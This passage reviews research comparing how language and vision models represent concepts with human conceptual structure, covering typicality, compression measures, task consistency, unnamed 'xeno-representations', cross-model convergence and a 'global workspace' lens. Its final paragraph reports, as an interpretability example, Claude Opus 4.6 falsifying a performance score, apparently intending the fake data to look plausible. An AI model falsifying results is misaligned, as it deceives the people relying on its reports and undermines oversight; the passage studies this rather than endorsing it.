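Researchers can ask a model the same question and apply the same kind of analysis to its answers. *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (Du et al., 2025) derives 66 dimensions from a multimodal model's choices. The human set also has 66 dimensions, but the equal number is weak evidence that the dimensions themselves match. For that, each model dimension would need a human counterpart that ranks the 1,854 objects in a similar order.

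In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, Mahner and colleagues (2025) found that vision networks relied more on visual properties and less on semantic ones than people did. A network could therefore agree with people for a different reason. For example, people might pair a tomato with a lemon because both are food, while a network might pair them because both are round.

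A dimension inferred from a model's choices describes its behavior and need not correspond to a subspace of its activations. A SPoSE dimension, for example, is a column of 1,854 numbers, one for each object, that helps summarize a table of similarities. A model could consistently choose as if it were comparing objects by how metallic they are, even if no single direction in its activations represented that quality. To test whether the two are connected, one could train a linear probe to predict each object's value on the dimension from the model's activations, then change the activations along the probe's direction and see whether the choices change.

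### Similar categories, weak typicality

In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models form the same categories as people and whether those categories have the same internal structure. They digitized three classic sets of typicality ratings, two from Eleanor Rosch's work in 1973 and 1975 and one from a 1978 study by McCloskey and Glucksberg. Together the sets cover 1,049 items in 34 categories. In these ratings, an orange is a typical fruit and a squash is not, and a dress is more typical clothing than a sticking plaster.

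The study covered more than 40 models with up to 72 billion parameters. To compare categories, Shani and colleagues grouped each model's vectors for the items using k-means, an algorithm that looks for compact clusters, with as many clusters as there were human categories. They scored the overlap between the clusters and the human categories with adjusted mutual information, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for chance-level agreement. They report an average of about 0.45 for input-layer vectors and about 0.55 for each model's best layer. BERT-large, with 340 million parameters, reached 0.60, matching or beating models a hundred times its size. In OLMo-7B, an open model with published training checkpoints, most of the agreement appeared within the first fifth of training.

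The paper's appendix gives reason to doubt the first of these averages. It lists input-layer scores for each model and each set of ratings, and none exceeds 0.29. BERT-large scores 0.20, 0.27 and 0.16, and a few models score at or slightly below zero. The same table has negative values for normalized mutual information, which cannot be negative, so some columns may be mislabeled. The evidence for shared categories therefore comes mainly from the best layers.

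To compare the internal structure of categories, Shani and colleagues measured how close each item's vector was to its category's vector, such as "robin" to "bird", and correlated this closeness with human typicality ratings. The table gives the correlations for the two larger sets of ratings, first in the input layer and then in the layer that best reproduced the categories.

| Model | Input layer, Rosch 1975 | Input layer, 1978 ratings | Best category layer, Rosch 1975 | Best category layer, 1978 ratings |
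|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word2Vec (one layer only) | 0.349 | 0.437 | 0.349 | 0.437 |
| BERT-large | 0.275 | 0.250 | 0.148 | 0.026 |
| CLIP text encoder (ViT-B/32) | 0.315 | 0.286 | 0.055 | 0.152 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.135 | 0.199 | 0.110 | 0.098 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.161 | 0.155 | 0.023 | 0.050 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.105 | 0.084 | 0.079 | −0.060 |

Most models scored below 0.2. The older Word2Vec did better than any modern text generator, and the layers that separated categories best were usually worse at typicality. Translating the items into Spanish, German, Italian and Russian gave similarly weak results. Shani and colleagues conclude that language models roughly reproduce people's category boundaries but not the structure within each category.

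This conclusion depends heavily on how one measures typicality. The main text says items were compared with the vector for the category's name, but the captions of the results tables say they were compared with the centre of a cluster. The difference could be large, because Kumar and colleagues found that generic descriptions such as "a very sweet food" were in a different part of the space from the names of foods, and the word "bird" may be similarly far from the names of birds. Zheng and colleagues used category averages and found correlations above 0.5 even with vectors from text, although their vectors, categories and ratings were different. The result for Llama 3 70B shows that one simple distance doesn't reproduce typicality, but a probe might still recover it from the same activations, as one could for sweetness.

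### Compression as an explanation

Shani and colleagues explain the difference by saying that language models compress information more aggressively than people do. They score a set of categories with a measure that has two parts:

$$\mathcal L=\Big[\log_2 N-\frac1N\sum_c n_c\log_2 n_c\Big]+\beta\,\Big[\frac1N\sum_c\sum_{i\in c}\|e_i-\bar e_c\|^2\Big].$$

Here N is the number of items, $n_c$ is the number in category c, $e_i$ is an item's vector and $\bar e_c$ is the average vector of its category. The first bracket, complexity, is the number of bits an item's category gives about which item it is, and is zero if everything is in one category. The second bracket, distortion, measures how far items lie from the centre of their category. A low total means a few tight categories cover all the items. In the main comparison, β is 1.

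In an invented example, a model places a robin at 0 on a line, a bat at 2, a penguin at 6 and a seal at 8. K-means groups the robin with the bat and the penguin with the seal. Each animal is then 1 away from the centre of its cluster, so the distortion, measured as the mean squared distance, is 1. People group the robin with the penguin and the bat with the seal, which puts each animal 3 away from its centre and raises the distortion to 9. Both groupings have a complexity of 1 bit, so complexity plus distortion is 2 for the k-means clusters and 10 for the human categories.

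In the real data, the models' clusters had lower totals than the human categories at every number of clusters tested. Shani and colleagues infer that human concepts sacrifice compactness for flexible reasoning and rich meaning.

The comparison gives little support for this inference. K-means searches for the clusters with the lowest distortion, which is half of the measure. The human categories are lists of words without vectors, so their distortion has to be calculated from a model's vectors. Clusters fitted to those vectors will almost always be tighter than categories that people formed for other reasons. The same would happen with k-means clusters of the SPoSE vectors, which come from human choices, so tighter clusters are weak evidence that a model compresses more aggressively than people do. The result mainly shows again that the human categories and the clusters are different groupings.

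Shani and colleagues also found no correlation between the measure and scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, in 13 instruction-tuned models (r = −0.20, p = 0.51). They take this as a sign that compactness doesn't predict ability. But a comparison of 13 models could easily miss a moderate relationship, and it doesn't show why human categories are less compact. In an appendix, they describe their measures more modestly, as one perspective among many.

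### Does the structure depend on the question?

If a model has a stable conceptual space, different tasks should reveal the same space. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (Suresh, Mukherjee et al., 2023) tested this with 15 tools and 15 reptiles and amphibians. The study estimated the similarities between the 30 concepts in three ways: from lists of features, from choices of which of two things is more like a third, and from ratings of pairs on a seven-point scale.

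They compared the resulting arrangements with a Procrustes analysis, which shifts, rotates and scales one set of points to fit another as closely as possible and reports the share of variation the fit explains. The three human arrangements agreed well, even though the features came from Belgian students writing in Dutch and the choices and ratings came from Americans working in English. The share of variation explained was 0.96 for features and choices, 0.84 for features and ratings, and 0.72 for choices and ratings.

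The table shows how well arrangements from GPT-3 matched the human ones.

| GPT-3's task | Human features | Human choices | Human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Choices | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| Ratings | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.51 |

GPT-3's ratings also explained less than half of the variation in its own features and choices. Suresh and colleagues suggest that language models may lack the stable core of knowledge that seems to guide people across tasks. A transformer computes every word's vector from the surrounding text, so changing the question can change the vector.

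Most of the inconsistency comes from the ratings. GPT-3's features and choices agreed at 0.72, the same level as people's choices and ratings. GPT-3 may have had trouble with the seven-point scale rather than with the concepts themselves. The 30 concepts fall into two very different groups, tools and reptiles. An arrangement that only separates them explains much of the variation, so a high score is better evidence for shared categories than for shared structure within them. Within each group, the clusters from GPT-3's choices looked quite unlike the human ones.

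Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, found much more stability in a newer model, LLaMA3-70B. They used a reverse dictionary task, in which the model reads several descriptions, each followed by the right word, and then has to produce the word for a new description, such as "moon" for "Earth's natural satellite". They treated the internal vector from which the model predicts the word as the model's representation of the concept. This avoids the ambiguity of words like "bat", which can mean an animal or a piece of sports equipment.

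LLaMA3-70B gave the exact word 79.5 per cent of the time with one example and 89.4 per cent with 24. The similarities between concepts also became more stable. Their correlation with those from 120 examples rose from 0.80 with one example to 0.97 with 24, even though the examples concerned other, randomly chosen concepts.

To rule out simple copying, Xu and colleagues included the test description itself among the examples but paired it with a wrong word or a random string. When this was the only example, the model repeated the wrong answer. As they added correct examples of other concepts, it increasingly gave the right word instead.

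The vectors had a rank correlation of 0.78 with human similarity ratings for pairs of words, compared with 0.46 for FastText, an older set of word vectors. In the THINGS triplets, people judged photographs, while LLaMA3-70B had only descriptions. The vectors predicted the human choice 52.4 per cent of the time, compared with 43.5 per cent for FastText. Vectors for individual word senses, built from word2vec and a dictionary-like database, came within three points of the large model, at 49.7 per cent.

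The two studies are compatible. Xu and colleagues varied the examples within one task, whereas Suresh and colleagues varied the task itself. A model could use stable similarities to find words and still give inconsistent ratings on a numerical scale. The results for LLaMA3-70B also do not contradict the weak typicality that Shani and colleagues found in a model of the same name and size. Similarity between pairs of concepts is a different measurement from closeness to a category, and a vector inferred from a full description may contain more information than a vector computed from a word alone.

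### Which models come closest

Studdiford and colleagues compared 77 open models to find out what a model needs to be human-like. They used 128 objects from THINGS, chosen to vary in familiarity, size, and whether they are alive or artificial. Each model answered 35,000 questions about which of two objects was more similar to a third. From these answers, the researchers built a 30-dimensional space for each model and compared it with the human space using Procrustes analysis.

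Instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to follow requests, was the strongest predictor of agreement with people. Individually, more parameters, more training text and a longer maximum input were also associated with better agreement, but large models tend to have all three. A regression that included the factors together, and accounted for differences between model families, explained 78 per cent of the variation in agreement. Instruction tuning raised the predicted score by 0.13. Wider internal layers and longer inputs had smaller positive effects, while the number of parameters had no significant effect of its own. Training on images as well as text predicted a score about 0.10 lower, though the sample had few such models.

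A repeat with 213 emotion words gave similar results. Agreement between models and people was better for containers and furniture than for animals and food, and better for items that people consider typical of their category. It also rose with models' scores on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks (r = 0.74). But GPT-5.4 matched people less closely than some open models with much lower benchmark scores, and FastText matched people surprisingly well for its size.

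Studdiford and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning brings a model's representations closer to human ones. But they built the spaces from the models' answers, and instruction tuning may mainly help a model answer the question it was asked, so that its choices reveal similarities it had already learned. Measuring activations before and after tuning could help distinguish these explanations. The researchers used answers rather than activations because no general rule identifies which layer to compare across such different models, and they acknowledge that their evidence is correlational.

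A Procrustes score also doesn't show whether the dimensions match. The method rotates the model's space to fit the human one, so a model with different axes could get a perfect score. The study measures internal structure over all the objects at once.

### Different features for different categories

Using a single score for all objects assumes that the same features matter for all of them. In most networks, the distance between two animals and the distance between two foods depend on the same features. People are usually thought to be more selective, representing each category by the dimensions along which its members differ. *Modeling Human Concepts with Subspaces in Deep Vision Models* (2025) reports two experiments that built this selectivity into a vision model. The researchers pruned the model's features separately for each category to bring its representations closer to human ones.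 Different categories kept different features and so occupied different subspaces.

Suppose a network has features for size, fur and glossiness. People might judge how similar animals are by size and fur, but judge fruits by size and glossiness. Keeping all three features would then add irrelevant differences in glossiness between animals and in fur between fruits. In conceptual spaces, pruning corresponds to a crude salience weighting in which each dimension's weight is either 0 or 1, and the experiments suggest that the best weights depend on the category.

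This kind of match concerns the internal structure of one category at a time. The network already has the features, but the researchers use human data to choose among them, and the network may not use the same selection when it classifies a picture. With many features and few objects, pruning could also pick features that fit by accident, so it's important to check that it selects the same ones when repeated with other objects from the category. The study also offers a first demonstration that such subspaces could help judge the quality of AI-generated images.

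### Training a model toward human dimensions

E and colleagues went a step further by using the human dimensions as training material. They wanted multimodal models to learn people's reasons as well as their choices. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Take a triplet that people have judged and use the 66 human dimensions to calculate the probability of the pair they chose.
2. Remove one dimension, recalculate, and repeat for all 66. Treat the dimension whose removal changes the probability most as the reason for the choice.
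3. Have a language model write an explanation of the choice based on that dimension.
4. Fine-tune the multimodal model to produce the explanation and then the choice.

In the triplet of abacus, beetle and bison, removing the "animal" dimension lowers the probability of pairing the beetle with the bison from 84 to 21 per cent. Removing "small" instead raises it to 91 per cent, and removing "wooden" does not change it. The explanation for the pairing would therefore be that both are animals.

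The training set mixed 80,000 examples of this kind with 228,000 ordinary image tasks so the models would keep their other abilities. The table shows how often three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3-VL model matched the human choice on 453,642 new triplets.

| Model size (parameters) | Answering at once | Reasoning step by step | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 41.5% | 53.4% | 56.8% |
| 8 billion | 40.5% | 52.3% | 57.0% |
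| 30 billion | 37.1% | 55.4% | 56.2% |

Guessing would score 33.3 per cent, and disagreement among people limits the best possible score to about 68.7 per cent. Training helped every model, but the gain over step-by-step reasoning fell from 3.4 points in the smallest model to 0.8 in the largest. Telling models to reason first made a much bigger difference, up to 18 points. So even in recent models, the measured similarities depend strongly on the prompt.

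Similar training also improved Qwen2.5-VL and Gemma 3, by 2.7 and 1.5 points. On 48 objects, it raised the correlation between the similarities implied by Qwen2.5-VL's choices and the similarities implied by people's choices, from 0.73 to 0.81. This is evidence that the model's internal structure became closer to people's. The effect on other abilities was mixed. All three Qwen3-VL models improved by three to four points on one general benchmark and declined by up to 3.6 points on another.

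Telling a model which dimension to use worked less well than training. When the prompt named the supposed reason, the accuracy of the smallest Qwen3-VL fell from 53.4 to 49.0 per cent. With a prompt that listed all 66 dimensions, its accuracy was 52.7 per cent. E and colleagues argue that a model must learn the dimensions during training before it can use them reliably.

They also compared the activations of the smallest Qwen3-VL with brain scans of four people looking at the same pictures. After training, the model's similarities between pictures matched those in the brain somewhat more closely. The published brain maps replace every decrease in the match with a value near zero, on the grounds that the decreases were tiny, so they show only where the match improved.

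None of these tests shows that the trained models now represent objects along the 66 dimensions. The explanations mention human dimensions because the training examples did. The supposed reasons come from a statistical model of people's choices, reduced to the single most influential dimension, and not from the people who made those choices. The main experiments compare the trained models with untrained ones, so it is uncertain how much the explanations contributed. Training another copy on the same triplets and answers, without explanations, would show whether the human dimensions helped or practice at the task was enough.

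## Model distinctions with no human name

Comparisons between networks and people can only cover qualities that people already distinguish. A network learns whatever helps it predict, so some of the dimensions it relies on may not match any human category. Researchers could easily miss such a dimension, because most methods for finding concepts either start from labelled examples or end with someone choosing a label.

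### Examples do not fix a meaning

Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, argues that methods that identify concepts from sets of examples are unreliable. A set of examples gives only part of a concept's extension, the things the concept applies to. The concept's meaning includes more, for instance that a cat is an animal and usually has fur. Two concepts with different meanings can agree on every example in the set, so the examples can't show which one the network has learned. Räz discusses a network that learned to recognise scenes such as airfields and hangars and seemed to have a neuron for aeroplanes. The neuron might instead respond to a shiny tube with horizontal bars, which appears in the same part of the picture.

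Suppose a layer has two neurons, one that responds to wings and one that responds to shiny tubes. A researcher looking for the concept "aeroplane" uses photographs of passenger jets as examples and of trees as counterexamples.

| Picture | Activation | Rule 1: first neuron above 1 | Rule 2: second neuron above 1 | Rule 3: sum above 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger jet | (2, 2) | yes | yes | yes |
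| Tree | (0, 0) | no | no | no |
| Cloth-covered biplane | (3, 0) | yes | no | yes |
| Steel railway carriage | (0, 3) | no | yes | yes |

All three rules sort the jets and trees perfectly, but they disagree about the biplane and the carriage, which the researcher never supplied. A linear probe that keeps its boundary as far as possible from both groups would follow rule 3, which matches neither concept. The probe would still score 100 per cent on any test containing only jets and trees.

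Another method compares the image regions that activate a neuron with a fixed list of labelled concepts and picks the best match. Räz objects that the best explanation on a list may be false if the true one isn't on it. The method would therefore give a distinction with no human name the closest label on the list, and the results would not show that a concept was missing.

He proposes two partial remedies. One is to combine methods that could fail for different reasons, such as a probe and a procedure that generates the picture a neuron responds to most strongly. If both methods indicate aeroplanes, the label is more credible. The other is to test the methods on synthetic data with labels for intermediate concepts, such as wings and tubes, as well as for the final classes. Both remedies should reduce mislabelling, but neither is likely to reveal an unnamed distinction, since a person still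 has to recognise the generated picture or think of the label in advance.

### Known concepts in conflict with a hidden one

In *Concept frustration*, Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) look for signs that a list of concepts is incomplete. They imagine someone who believes that the Earth is flat and describes places by their distance from the North Pole and from the South Pole. On the surface, moving towards one pole means moving away from the other. But a traveller who descends below the surface gets closer to both, and the believer can't make sense of this without the concept of depth.

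Their definition involves two known concepts, r and l, and an unlabelled direction j from a sparse autoencoder. Let Z be the similarity between the two known concepts and S the similarity of each to the unlabelled direction. The three are frustrated if

$$\operatorname{sign}(Z_{rl})\neq\operatorname{sign}(S_{rj}\,S_{lj}).$$

Both distances shrink as depth increases, so both values of S are negative and their product is positive. One would therefore expect the two distances to rise and fall together, but Z is negative. Parisini and colleagues call this a contradiction, which is a little strong. Three directions in a plane, each 120 degrees from the others, have a cosine of −0.5 for every pair and fit the definition, yet they are consistent. They only contradict what someone would expect from knowing two of the three cosines.

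To measure frustration, the researchers train three small models on the same activations. The first, a concept bottleneck model, predicts the known concepts and then uses only those to predict the answer, which gives each known concept a direction. The second is the sparse autoencoder. The third is an unrestricted classifier, which shows which directions matter for the task. They then replace the ordinary inner product of two directions q and d with $q^{\top}\bar F d$, where

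$$\bar F=\operatorname{average}\big[\,p(1-p)\,g\,g^{\top}\big].$$

Here p is the classifier's probability for one of the two answers, and g is the direction in which a small change to the activation raises the classifier's score fastest. The average covers inputs for which the classifier gives the two answers similar probabilities. Two directions count as similar if moving the activation along either one changes the answer in the same way.

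In 50 simulations of a round Earth and 50 of a flat one, frustration was higher by this measure on the round Earth (p = 0.005), while ordinary cosines showed no reliable difference. In a further test on 600 artificial data sets, the bottleneck model was less accurate when the hidden concepts opposed the correlations among the known concepts than when they reinforced them. The unrestricted classifier did equally well in both cases.

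If g pointed the same way for every input, every similarity would be 1 or −1, and no three directions could be frustrated. In the 600 data sets, the activations and the quantity that decides the answer both depend linearly on the concepts, apart from random noise, so the best possible classifier has a g with this property. The frustration measured there must therefore come from how the trained classifier differs from the best one, and a better classifier might show less.

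The two tests on real data used model activations. One studied sarcasm in 28,000 headlines with the language model DeBERTa-v3-base, and the other studied photographs of gulls and terns with the vision model CLIP. For sarcasm, the known concepts were positive and negative sentiment, and the hidden concept was sentiment intensity. For the birds, the known concepts were white upperparts and a gull-like shape, and the hidden concept was a solid wing pattern. In both tests, frustration between the two known concepts was higher when the researchers withheld the hidden concept than when they included it. The p-value was 0.0488 both times, just under the usual threshold, and came from ten rounds of cross-validation with overlapping training sets.

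People have names for sentiment intensity and wing patterns, so these tests show at most that the method can detect when a familiar concept is missing. In principle it could also detect a missing concept that is unfamiliar, but someone would still have to interpret the resulting direction.

### Finding a distinction without translating it

In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) ask what to do if interpretation fails. They use M for the distinctions that a model represents and uses, and H for those in M that people can adequately relate to their own concepts. They call the rest, $X = M\setminus H$, xeno-representations. A distinction doesn't belong in X just because people have no word for it. Russian has separate everyday words for lighter and darker blue where English has one, but an English speaker understands the difference at once.

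Their main proposal is to separate identification from interpretation. Researchers identify a representation when they can say how to locate it, reproduce it and change it with stable effects. They interpret it when they can say what it distinguishes in human terms. They could identify a representation without being able to interpret it, just as a biologist can track an animal's call, play it back and predict the response without knowing what the call means.

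A mathematical argument is meant to show how many distinctions without a human name there could be. In the broadest sense, a property of a network's internal states is any set of those states. If there are infinitely many states, then by Cantor's theorem there are uncountably many such sets. Finite descriptions are countable because they can be listed in order, so most properties would have no finite description.

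Real networks compute with finite precision, so they have a finite number N of states and $2^N$ properties. Most of these properties can only be described at great length. Ten neurons that can each be on or off have 1,024 states and about $10^{308}$ properties. With an alphabet of 100 symbols, there are about $10^{200}$ descriptions of up to 100 characters, so fewer than one property in $10^{108}$ can have a description that short.

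The calculation is correct, but it applies equally to ten light switches. Nearly all of these properties are arbitrary lists of states that nothing depends on. The infinite version is even less relevant, because a network can only use properties that have a finite description. Its weights and program are a finite text, so any distinction a neuron draws can be described, for example as "the states in which this neuron exceeds 0.3". Some distinctions may lack a short description in terms that people understand, but counting sets doesn't show how often trained networks rely on them. Pierucci and colleagues largely accept this. They say that most of the sets are not representations, and they leave the existence of xeno-representations as an empirical question.

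Existing methods are biased against finding distinctions that have no human name, which is a better reason to take the possibility of them seriously. Probes need labels, and researchers usually judge even unsupervised methods by whether the results make sense to a person. Published features may look familiar partly because of how people searched for them.

### A test programme and its weak point

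Under the proposed programme, a candidate has to meet three conditions:

- Researchers can find the same structure again across a defined set of contexts.
- Intervening on it changes the model's computation or behaviour.
- Attempts to label it give weak or unstable results while the structure itself stays stable.

The second condition needs careful controls, including equally large changes in random directions, and a test on new data with the procedure fixed beforehand. Pierucci and colleagues suggest summarizing the evidence with a Bayes factor,

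$$BF_{10}=\frac{P(D\mid H_1)}{P(D\mid H_0)},$$

where D is the data, $H_0$ attributes the changes to context and general disruption, and $H_1$ adds an effect specific to the candidate. The effect itself can be strange. One of their examples is a higher chance that the first and fifteenth words of a text both contain the letter "a". Researchers can also map the candidate's surroundings, for instance by measuring which known representations lie near it.

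Pierucci and colleagues have not yet carried out the programme, and all the xeno-representations they describe are hypothetical. Some don't fit the definition. For example, the "echoid" makes distant tokens more likely to share a spelling feature, and they themselves say it can be described completely in human terms.

The third condition is the hardest to establish, because failing to find a label doesn't show that there isn't one. For example, the automatic labels for the pieces of Goodfire's rhyme curve all missed rhyme, which is an ordinary idea. Huang and Hahn found no clear interpretation for six subspaces in two layers of GPT-2, but these could be mixtures of familiar information that the method failed to separate. The choice of estimator can also change which subspace researchers find, so they should find a candidate with several methods before calling it native to the model.

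### Agreement between networks

A representation that very different networks all learn is less likely to be a quirk of one network's training. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which is that as models become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if some learn from images and others from text.

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) repeated the comparison with 1,024 image-text pairs. A vision model processes the images and a language model processes the texts. One can then compare the two sets of activations globally, using the similarities between all the items, or locally, by counting how many of an item's 10 nearest neighbours are the same in both models.

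Global scores tend to rise with a model's size even when the activations being compared are unrelated. For such activations with d dimensions and n items, the expected score grows roughly with d/n, which went up to 8 in this comparison. Their expected overlap of neighbours is 10/1,023, or about 1 per cent, regardless of d. Deeper models also have an advantage because researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, and more layers mean more chances of a high score.

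To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the pairs so that each image goes with the wrong text, recalculate the score many times and find the threshold τ that chance exceeds only 5 per cent of the time. The calibrated score is

$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right).$$

For instance, a small model might score 0.40 with a threshold of 0.30, and a larger one 0.60 with a threshold of 0.55. Their calibrated scores are 0.14 and 0.11, so the apparent improvement disappears. When the score is the best match over all layers, the shuffled versions are also scored by their best match over all layers.

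Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of models, combining language models from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families with five kinds of vision model. Calibration lowered the correlation between the main global measure and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. The models agreed on which items were neighbours but not on how far away they were. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an Aristotelian representation hypothesis, according to which networks converge on local neighbourhoods. This claim is weaker than the Platonic representation hypothesis, which implies it.

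*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that a low global score could mean that models disagree about relations between items or only about distances, and tests these two possibilities separately at both scales. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) arrange the possible criteria for agreement in a lattice, with the Platonic claim at the top and the evidence from shared neighbours near the bottom. They call their account the Lattice Representation Hypothesis, which is unrelated to Xiong's hypothesis of the same name.

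Models of the same type may have more in common. In *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) used a similar calibration to compare 23 language models with up to 32 billion parameters. They measured how a word's activation moves when the prompt draws attention to aspects of the word such as its sensory properties or the feelings it evokes. Activations for different words moved in different directions, but the pattern of movements was similar enough across models that one model's pattern helped predict how activations for new words would move in another.

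Models can agree with each other without agreeing with people. Language models learn from overlapping collections of text with similar training methods, so they could all learn the same useful distinction even if no person makes it. For example, two models might both place a certain kind of legal clause next to a certain kind of programming error, and their neighbourhoods would match. When compared directly with people, models reproduce broad human categories much better than human judgements of how typical each item is of its category. Agreement between models could still help the search for unnamed distinctions, since a candidate that recurs in several independently trained networks is less likely to be an accident.

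### How much activity is tied to words

A different approach is to ask how much of a model's activity relates to words that it could say. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, estimate this in Anthropic's Claude models with a tool they call the Jacobian lens. For each layer ℓ they calculate

$$J_\ell=\mathbb E\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],\qquad t'\ge t,$$

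which is the average effect that a small change to the residual stream h at token t has on the final layer, at that token and later ones. The average covers 1,000 texts. Combining $J_\ell$ with the model's unembedding vectors gives every token in the vocabulary a direction. Moving an activation along the direction for "spider" makes the model more likely to say "spider" at some point.

The J-space contains every activation that is a sum of a few such directions with positive weights. It is not a subspace in the ordinary sense. Without the limit to a few directions at a time, it could fill the whole residual stream, because there are more tokens than dimensions. Gurnee and colleagues describe the exact limit as somewhat arbitrary.

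According to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), the J-space contains no more than a few dozen concepts at once, and over nine tenths of the model's internal activity lies outside it. Claude uses the J-space for some tasks but not for others. When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, Claude answered 6 instead of 8 after the experimenters replaced the "spider" pattern with "ant". When they removed the J-space's most active contents throughout a text, multi-step reasoning dropped to near zero, but Claude still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before.

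The other nine tenths include concepts that have ordinary human names. In one experiment, Anthropic replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space while Claude was reading a Spanish passage. Claude then named the language as French, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish. Claude must therefore have also represented the language as Spanish somewhere outside the J-space. Earlier research has found representations of parts of speech and of the length of a line in characters, which people can describe even if a model rarely mentions them. In its basic form, the lens also misses concepts that take several tokens to write. The remainder may also contain distinctions with no human name, but its size is weak evidence of how many there are.

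Labels inside the J-space are also uncertain, because they come from the words that a direction promotes. While Claude Opus 4.6 was falsifying a performance score, the pattern for "realistic" became active. Anthropic suggests that this probably reflects an intention to make the fake data look plausible. The lens shows only that this kind of activation tends to make the model say "realistic". The same pattern would be expected if Claude were judging whether the whole task was real.
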